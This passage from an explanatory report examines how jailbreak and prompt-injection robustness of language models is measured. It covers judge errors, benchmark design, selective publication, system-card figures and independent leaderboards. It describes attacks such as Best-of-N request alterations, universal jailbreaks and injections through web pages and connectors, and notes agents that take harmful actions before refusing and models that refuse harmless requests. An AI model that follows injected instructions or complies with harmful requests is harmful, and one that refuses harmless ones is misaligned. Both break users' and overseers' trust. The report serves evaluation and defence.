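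Repeated attempts multiply false positives in the same way as real successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have a measured success rate of 39 percent over 50 attempts and 98 percent over 392. (This assumes that the errors are independent.)

### Requests that are not harmful

A high success rate may only mean that the requests were harmless and the model was right to answer them. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that major providers prohibit. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with 31 to 52 percent of them, and with 80 to 94 percent in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were ordinary questions. Some in the adult-content category asked how dating apps or subscription websites work.

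They then checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. The share of violations could therefore be from 10 to 80 percent, depending on how strictly one reads the policy. Many of the requests ask whether the model can do something prohibited, without giving the details it would need to do it. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category, at over 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite the explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

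The same requests also affect the 0.83 for plain repetition and the 0.88 for the best jailbreak, since both include questions that a safe model may answer. Comparing categories is also a problem because nobody has matched their difficulty, and one may contain blatant requests while another contains subtle ones.

### What three benchmarks fixed in 2024

Three groups published shared tests in early 2024 to make jailbreak results comparable. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test procedures in earlier work on automated attacks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes a public leaderboard built with RobustBench's code. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) focuses on whether a jailbroken answer is of any use to the attacker.

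Jailbreak benchmarks use different sets of requests. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular earlier set, asked for bomb-making instructions, and that other sets included questions that no model could answer or that models would answer without a jailbreak. They selected 313 distinct requests that leading models refused and that had checkable answers. HarmBench's designers removed requests that many people would make for legitimate reasons. They set aside 100 of its 510 requests for tuning and prohibited tuning on the other 410. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, to expose models that refuse everything. Its maintainers flag any model or defence that refuses more than 90 percent of the harmless requests.

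**The number of attempts.** HarmBench and JailbreakBench judge one response to each altered request and generate it without randomness, so sampling the final answer again can't raise the score. An attack can still query the model many times while searching for the altered request, so JailbreakBench also reports the average number of queries. On Vicuna, an open model, the PAIR attack succeeded on 69 percent of requests with an average of 34 queries, while the GCG attack succeeded on 80 percent with 256,000. Another attack reached 90 percent on Llama 2 with an average of 25 queries, but that count excludes the queries its designers used to prepare its template and starting point.

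Judging one fixed response makes attacks easier to compare but can underestimate the risk in real use. Many products generate a different answer each time, and a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the model's response could change the success rate by up to 30 percent when the judge looked for set phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), but JailbreakBench uses 150 by default, so scores from the two are still not directly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues think the length effect points to a faulty judge, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer should rarely make it harmless. In that case, fixing the length makes the error more uniform but doesn't remove it.

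**The definition of success.** HarmBench counts most answers as successes if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked. A program that doesn't work still counts, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness separately from ability. Souly and colleagues measure both:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse and gets 0.25 on both ratings scores 0.25, but a refusal check would count it as a full success. HarmBench's definition suits a test of refusal training, while the StrongREJECT score is closer to what matters for misuse.

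The difference is large because jailbreaks often make answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model with no safety training to make it refuse, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse. An earlier paper had reported a 43 percent success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

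They compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. A search for refusal phrases overestimated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ranking of jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The HarmBench judge and the main version of their own judge each overestimated the average score by 0.01, and their rankings had correlations of 0.82 and 0.85 respectively with the human ranking. These two judges therefore gave similar results on these responses despite their different definitions of success.

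Scores also depend heavily on how attacks are combined. In Souly and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak had an average score of 0.74, but choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request raised the average to 0.95.

**The choice of judge.** Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 300 examples labelled by three experts. The last two columns of the table show the success rates each judge would report if the true rates were 10 and 50 percent, calculated from these results with the error formula.

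| Judge | False-positive rate (%) | Real successes missed (%) | Reported if truth is 10% | Reported if truth is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 64.2 | 9.1 | 67 | 78 |
| HarmBench judge | 26.8 | 12.7 | 33 | 57 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 21 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.6 | 5.5 | 20 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 18 | 50 |
| Llama Guard | 9.0 | 60.9 | 12 | 24 |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B, which agreed with the experts most often and which anyone can download. It would still give a success rate of 20 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. Llama Guard misses most real successes, but its estimate would be the closest in that case because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. The measured false-positive rates may overstate those in ordinary use, since a third of the examples were harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones.

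JailbreakBench doesn't allow submissions to use its judge, to discourage attackers from fitting their methods to it. The maintainers also reserve the right to read the submitted answers and flag entries with many false positives. But the benchmark applies the same judge to every model, so the ranking can still be distorted if the judge makes more errors on some models than on others.

### Judges re-tested in 2025 and 2026

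A judge whose labels match human labels on one set of responses may do much worse on another. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could increase the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Models and jailbreaks produce answers in different styles, so these errors can affect comparisons between them.

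*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to five kinds of attack on four models. The StrongREJECT judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench judge was right about 45 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, and up to 58 percent on those of a larger Gemma model.

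These accuracies are lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the selection removed the obvious refusals that judges handle easily. Because of the selection, we also can't tell from this study how many harmful answers the StrongREJECT judge missed. But false positives among flagged responses are the errors that inflate success rates when an attack gets many attempts. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, had the highest measured success rate. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful.

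That correction may lower Best-of-N's success rate too much. If a request produces many flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than for a single response. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting a success. It also warns against relying on a panel of judges, because the judges were almost unanimously wrong on some requests.

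Judges can also undercount successful jailbreaks. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight language-model judges the same 900 responses and the same instructions to label each one as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The measured compliance rate ranged from 1.0 to 24.8 percent. Three small models produced the lowest rates, mostly because they labelled compliant answers as evasions, especially when the jailbreak had presented the request as fiction or history. Without those three, the range was 12.2 to 24.8 percent.

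On a second set of 900 responses, one of the small judges found no compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78 percent of the responses. The reference judge had labelled 71.6 percent as refusals, so a program that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with it nearly as often. Bin Safi used single-word labels and did not test judges trained for this task, so the result may not apply to such judges.

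After one judge had labelled the responses, Bin Safi also measured the effect of settling unclear cases, such as answers that explain how to prevent the crime in question. Settling these cases and reconciling separate labelling sessions raised the share of non-refusals from 42.3 to 58.7 percent, but the share of compliant answers only from 21.8 to 22.0 percent. A paper that defined success as "did not refuse" could have raised its success rate by 16 points this way without collecting new responses.

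General-purpose judges err in different directions. Bin Safi's *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that when such judges flagged a response they were usually right, but the share of harmful responses they caught was erratic. The contrast with *A Coin Flip for Safety* probably reflects different judges and selections of responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation procedures, including those of HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, and used the same underlying model wherever a procedure needed a general-purpose judge. The procedures still differed in how well they agreed with people, so naming the judge model is not enough to make a result comparable.

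Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to report a judge's error rates separately for each target model and jailbreak, which requires human labels. Bin Safi's proposal takes less work but catches fewer faults. It asks researchers to publish the exact instructions, the number of responses under each label, and the rates of both compliance and non-refusal. Readers could then spot a judge that labels hundreds of responses as evasions and none as compliance.

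### Refusals by a filter and by the model behind it

Tests of defences can also combine refusals from different sources in one figure. Many systems place a filter in front of the model, and either can refuse a request. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of refusal by counting how often the filter's fixed refusal message appeared. They used one text filter, two models and 100 requests per test, and varied what the filter could read.

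| What the filter reads | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a placeholder, because the request is in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can create either of the first two situations. The third occurs only in testing, when an evaluator gives the filter the benchmark's original wording instead of the disguised request that a deployed filter would receive. This mistake lowered the measured attack success rate from between 25 and 48 percent to 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues traced it to published test code that stores only one version of each request, so researchers can repeat it without noticing.

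The filter's share of refusals does not show how much harm it prevents, since the model might have refused the same requests without it. To measure the filter's effect, evaluators also have to run the attacks on the model alone.

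## Selective publication on Chatbot Arena and in developers' own reports

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by which answers its users prefer. It doesn't measure robustness, but researchers have used it to estimate how much a developer can gain from selective publication when all models take the same test. Developers can try many versions of a model on the site in private and then publish only one version's score. They have more freedom when they report how well their models resist jailbreaks and prompt injection, because they also choose the test.

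### Twenty-seven private versions

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, the site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. On the usual scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a 10-point lead should therefore win 51.4 percent of its contests, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent.

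Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected Chatbot Arena contests from January to March 2025 and searched them for unreleased models. They traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta then released one model, which ranked second on the leaderboard. The start-up Reka had one private model on the site, and academic laboratories had none.

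Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, in Chatbot Arena to test how much a second try could improve a developer's best score. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena objected, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. The intervals were about ±21 points, so if they are 95 percent intervals, the scores of two identical entries would differ by about 12 points on average by chance. But a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

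### The best of N noisy scores

Suppose a developer enters N equally good versions, and each score has a normally distributed error with standard error σ. As with the best of several training runs, the best score then exceeds their true score by σ × e(N) on average. Collecting four times as many votes halves both the standard error and this gain.

| Versions tested | e(N) | Average gain if σ = 10 points | Average gain if σ = 5 points |
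|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

Singh and colleagues estimated a much larger gain by simulation. Their preprint reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and was unrelated to Arena's data. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the last column of the table.

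Most of the disagreement is about whether the versions differ in quality. If their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and σ is 10, the combined spread is √(20² + 10²) = 22.4 points. The best of 27 versions will score about 45 points above the average version. Around 9 of those points are luck and disappear with new votes, while the other 36 reflect a real difference in quality.

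Arena considers the real part a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair if the developer releases the version it tested. But a rival whose versions vary as much, and whose best is just as good, would score 36 points lower on average if it entered only one, chosen blindly. The ranking therefore partly reflects how many versions each company tested.

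A model version can also win more votes without getting better at other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained models on different proportions of Arena data and found relative gains of up to 112 percent on the ArenaHard test, but little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the figure doesn't apply to its leaderboard because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard, which suggests that some of the gain would carry over, but doesn't show how much.

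Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, while Arena sells evaluations to model developers. They also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues inferred from the uneven numbers that only some companies knew they could test several versions. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and allowed any developer to do so, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

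### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until the released model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its later, broader policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until there are "enough fresh votes", without giving a number.

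Another rule deals with a different problem, which arose with the release of Llama 4. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which the site's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a version customized to please voters. The operators then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. Developers who want a score at launch through Arena's early-release route must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it differs.

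Arena has also fixed some smaller problems. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing to users without announcing the change, compared with 47 it had officially retired. Arena now publishes a list of retired models. Its April 2026 policy included a sentence letting developers choose the standing instructions for a public model during testing. The later version omits that sentence.

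The policy still lets developers test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its score has settled. They can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. New votes correct for lucky scores, but the policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of private versions, so readers can't tell whether a model was the only version tested or the best of 27.

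### One model, three injection rates

On Arena, a developer can choose among versions of a model, and in its own safety report it can also choose among tests and settings for a single version. *System cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models, often include prompt injection results.

VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures in 2026. Anthropic had professional attackers try to hijack Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. With extended thinking on (the model reasons at length before it acts) and product safeguards off, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded. Turning the safeguards on reduced the rate to 0.5 percent, or about six of the 1,290 attempts. With safeguards on and thinking off, no attempt succeeded.

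A company could have reported any one of these three rates alone. Anthropic published all three, and VentureBeat notes that its 31.5 percent was the highest injection figure from any of the companies that spring. That figure is also the relevant one for customers who build their own browser agent on the model, since they don't get the product's safeguards.

OpenAI published a single figure for GPT-5.5, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. GPT-5.4 had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the share that succeeded rose more than 18-fold, from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI did not describe this as a regression, whereas Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding.

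Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no number. Anthropic published one for Gemini 3 Pro in a comparison with its own Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of up to 92 percent for competing models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The benchmark came from the security firm Gray Swan, but Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and a company has little reason to publish a comparison it loses.

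Meta reported results for guardrail software rather than for a model. On AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks, its guardrails lowered the attack success rate from 17.6 percent to 1.75 percent.

### What the reports hold constant

The table covers reports from late 2025 to September 2026. A dash marks a missing detail. ART and IPI are Gray Swan benchmarks for prompt injection.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Adaptive attack? | Safeguards | Kept from the previous report? |
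|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 1, 10 and 100 | No, but other tests were | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Injection while coding | 1 and 200 | Yes | Off and on | Yes, compared with Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Injection in a browser | 10 per environment | Yes | Off and on | Older models took the same test |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI | 1 and 15 | No, 1,130 prepared attacks | – | Replaced ART; Opus 4.8 also tested |
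| Claude Opus 5.5 | Several injection tests | – | – | – | Compared with Opus 5 on every test |
| GPT-5.2 | StrongREJECT jailbreaks, filtered | – | No | – | Easy requests removed; GPT-5.1 also tested |
| GPT-5.5 | Injection through connectors | One score | No, known attacks | – | Compared with GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | Injection attacks from GPT-Red | – | Written by a trained attack model | – | New source of attacks |
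| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own cyber jailbreaks | – | – | – | Compared with GPT-5.6 |
| Gemini 3 | No published injection test | – | – | – | – |

Many of these figures can't be compared, if only because they are based on different numbers of attempts. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 4.7 percent with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100.

A test's difficulty can change even if its name doesn't. VentureBeat's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives an attack success rate of zero across 200 attempts in a coding environment without safeguards. In May, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 7.03 percent on a single attempt, with extended thinking on and safeguards off. The model may have become more vulnerable, or the attacker may have improved, since an adaptive attacker is software that its makers update. Running the newer attacker on the older model would settle the question. Anthropic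 did something similar in the browser test, where the rates without safeguards were 50.7 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 5.9 percent for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI and Anthropic report different kinds of jailbreak results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its own set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. OpenAI's figures are refusal rates on a private set of attacks, while Anthropic's finding depends on how hard people searched and where Anthropic sets the threshold for "critical".

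### Good and bad reasons to change a test

Developers sometimes have to replace a test because it has become too easy. TechFeed reports that Anthropic stopped using ART because Claude models had nearly saturated it. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, supports this. It reports an attack success rate against that model of 0.1 percent with one attempt and close to zero even with 100, which leaves little room for a benchmark to show further progress.

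Anthropic also tested an older model on the replacement benchmark, which covers 28 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5. That comparison is fair, but comparing the 2.0 percent with the 63 percent for Opus 4.5 would not be, because the benchmark and the number of attempts changed as well as the model.

According to TechFeed, Anthropic helped develop the new benchmark with Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Anthropic calls the benchmark external in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026). That may reasonably describe who ran the test, but readers could take it to mean that Anthropic had no part in designing it. At 2.0 percent, the benchmark may also need replacing soon.

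OpenAI had a similar reason for changing its jailbreak test. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI explains that it removed the StrongREJECT requests that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. Suppose a model handles 990 of 1,000 requests safely, including 800 that every model handles safely. Removing those 800 lowers its score from 99 to 95 percent. The filter therefore makes OpenAI's models look worse, so cherry-picking is an unlikely motive. However, the test can no longer detect when a new model starts failing on one of the removed requests.

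On the filtered set, the instant version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the automated grader and the rest to what appeared to be a real regression. Checking a surprising result is good practice, but a company that checks its grader only after bad results will bias its reported scores upward, because grading errors in its favor will go uncorrected.

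The change between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 made the test harder, at least in principle. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses. These attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 percent of the time when the attacker typed them directly, and 3.77 percent when they were hidden in material that the model read. The second figure is close to the 3.7 percent implied by GPT-5.5's score, but the two don't show whether the models are equally robust, because GPT-5.5 faced known attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol faced new ones. A comparison would require running GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.5 as well.

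Google's change is the hardest to defend. VentureBeat found that Google had moved prompt injection out of the model card for Gemini 3 and into a separate safety framework, whose red-team tests did not cover prompt injection. The article mentions no explanation. Gemini 3 may well be more resistant to prompt injection than earlier models, but outsiders can't check the claim without a named test or any figures for the models.

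### From the system card to the headline

A product announcement can also omit a caveat that appears in the system card. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. The list of improvements in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection" and doesn't mention the exception.

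An attack success rate of zero makes a good headline. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Opus 4.8 had already reached zero in 129 environments with safeguards on and thinking off, so how much Opus 5 improved depends on the settings used for the new figure. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

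In 2026, a commissioned test of Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported an attack success rate of 0.00 percent, but most attack attempts succeeded in a later targeted test with a small sample.

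## Shared robustness tests for language models in 2026

When an outside group runs one test on several companies' models, that group, rather than the developers, has to choose the attacks, the settings and the results to publish.

Shared robustness tests were rare until recently. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on leading models. Nothing ensured that evaluators used the same benchmarks for all the major models. By December 2026, at least four organizations were running common tests: the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the security firm Gray Swan, the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Arena.

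### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a *universal jailbreak*. A universal jailbreak is a reusable attack that works on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one field, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They built 1,500 attacks from them, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields. Outside experts checked the more technical half, partly to weed out requests with an innocent use.

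Trying every attack on every request would take 540,000 responses per model, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks first. They tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack that works on 75 percent of requests has a 97 percent chance of passing the first round, so the screening should miss few universal jailbreaks.

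| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These counts depend heavily on who builds the attacks. Against Grok 4.5, 6 percent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. The order of the models still stayed the same.

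The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, not a measured price. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, then at 95 percent confidence, up to about 0.3 percent of such attacks could still be universal jailbreaks. This kind of bound rises with the number of failed attacks, so a tester with twice the budget could report roughly twice the cost for the same model.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the test conditions as identical, but Timm and colleagues list some differences. In the first round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning, while the other two models ran at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the two models that did best at a disadvantage and can't explain their lead. The automated judge also missed 23.6 percent of the successful attacks that human labellers found, so the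 true counts are probably higher.

### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models. The main figure in those two tests is the chance that a jailbreak gets past the safeguards in one attempt. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026.

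Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It also says that it publishes every result, which rules out the simplest kind of cherry-picking, but the company still decides which tests to run on each model. The report on GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, the one on GPT-6.2 Sol has nine and the one on Gemini 4 Neon has eight. Astra and Neon therefore have at most eight tests in common. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan leaves out tests to favour anyone, and some tests may not suit every model.

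### Scoring harmless requests too

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on both of these tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which applies common jailbreak techniques. One of the public tests, *FORTRESS* (2025), pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one. Another, Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, includes harmless questions on sensitive subjects that models tend to refuse.

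The index is a weighted mean in which refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones, and the choice of weights can change the ranking. Suppose model A refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90 percent and answers 95 percent. In an ordinary weighted average, B leads by 91.7 to 88.7 if refusals count double, but A leads by 95.2 to 90.5 if they count nine times as much.

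Artificial Analysis limits the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes refusals easier to score, but the test doesn't measure how a model behaves in less clear-cut cases.

### Agents that act before they refuse

Arena's ranking, published on December 3, 2026, tests whether models carry out dangerous tasks, not just describe them. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) five times. The models worked in an environment cut off from the internet, and other models judged whether they had helped.

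On average, the models complied in 15 percent of runs and complied at least once in five runs with 28.8 percent of requests. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash did worst, at 44.2 and 68.3 percent. If its chance of complying had been 44.2 percent for every request, it would have complied at least once in five runs with 95 percent of them, so its compliance rate must vary widely between requests.

In 29.5 percent of cases, a model took an action before it refused. A judge that read only the final answer would record a refusal, so tests of agents need a definition of success that also covers the model's earlier actions.

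### Who controls the tests

| Test | The same for every model | Secret | Main figure | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 1,500 attacks and 360 requests | Details of successful attacks, except from developers and approved researchers | Number and cost of universal jailbreaks | New models as they appear, with periodic changes to the attacks |
| Gray Swan | Items of each benchmark | All items | Chance of a break in one attempt | New models, new benchmark versions and new contests |
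| Artificial Analysis | Five component tests | Four of the five are public | Weighted mean over harmful and harmless requests | New models, with more harms and stronger attacks planned |
| Arena | 735 requests, five runs each | – | Share of runs in which the model complies | Closed models to follow |

It is harder to establish who pays for these tests. FAR.AI calls itself independent but does not name a funder for the leaderboard in its announcement. Gray Swan is a business and names no funder on the tracker's front page. One recent addition to the tracker is a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to be testing a model it helped make. Arena sells evaluations to model developers.

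Artificial Analysis lists 26 partners for the risk taxonomy it published alongside the index, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, which make their own models. Partners don't necessarily pay, but industry partners helped identify which harms the index should cover. Gray Swan and Scale AI, the company behind *FORTRESS*, are also partners, so the index and the tracker aren't entirely independent. Agreement between them is somewhat weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected tests.

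### When two tests disagree

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose testers try each of 100 attacks on each of 100 requests. Against model A, every attack works on six requests. Against model B, one attack works on 80 requests and the other 99 never work. The break rate per attempt is 6 percent for A and 0.8 percent for B, so B looks safer by Gray Swan's measure. But B has a universal jailbreak and A has none, so A looks safer by FAR.AI's measure. An attacker who can look up the one working attack online would find B easier to break.

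Claude Opus 4.8 got very different results in two tests. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, but in Anthropic's own browser test, almost a third of the prompt injections succeeded without safeguards. Both results can be right because the tests differed. In the first, FAR.AI sent prepared requests for dangerous help through Anthropic's normal service, with whatever filters it applies. In the second, attackers could adapt their attacks to the model. Anthropic's product safeguards stopped nearly all of the browser attacks, so the choice of safeguards explains much of the difference.

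FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's results agree more closely on how companies compare, although the figures above come from different generations of models. OpenAI's model did better than Google's in both tests. The gap was about fourfold in Gray Swan's chemical test, far smaller than the gap in FAR.AI's costs. The newer Gemini may be better protected, but the gaps would differ in size even for the same two models, because Gray Swan measured the success rate of single attempts and FAR.AI measured the cost of a universal jailbreak.

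Comparisons between open and closed models also depend on whether the models are tested with safety filters. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst in Gray Swan's tracker. In its own index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open ones without safety filters. This is realistic for an attacker, who can download an open model and leave the filters out, but a company that runs the same model behind a filter may get much better protection than its score indicates.

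### Humanity's First Exam

A model can also be unreliable without any attacker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in families of four closely related versions. The questions cover skills such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple formatting rule.

The five best models can look perfect, nearly perfect or fairly unreliable, depending on the scoring rule. All five scored 100 percent when they needed only one success in four tries, and 96 to 98 percent on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the versions in a family.

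Much of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time. The strict rule still separates models that score within two points of each other on a single try. Under the strict rule, their scores range from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

The exam can't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues gave five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) four tries at each starting question, and kept the question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. This favors questions that those five models get wrong, so a model from another company might do better simply because its weaknesses are different.

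*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) avoids this kind of selection. It takes questions from existing benchmarks, rewords each at least five times, and sorts them by whether a model answers correctly in every wording, in some or in none. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish a model that answers the same 80 percent of questions correctly in every wording from one that answers every question correctly in 80 percent of its wordings.

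Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that Kelly and colleagues work for Google, but that a rival's model leads the exam. This makes it unlikely that Google designed the exam to favor its own models.

### The dispute over static tests

FAR.AI's attacks are static. They may include a prepared follow-up message but don't change in response to a model's refusals. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search for a weakness by trial and error, because such a search is too expensive to run across so many attacks and requests. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

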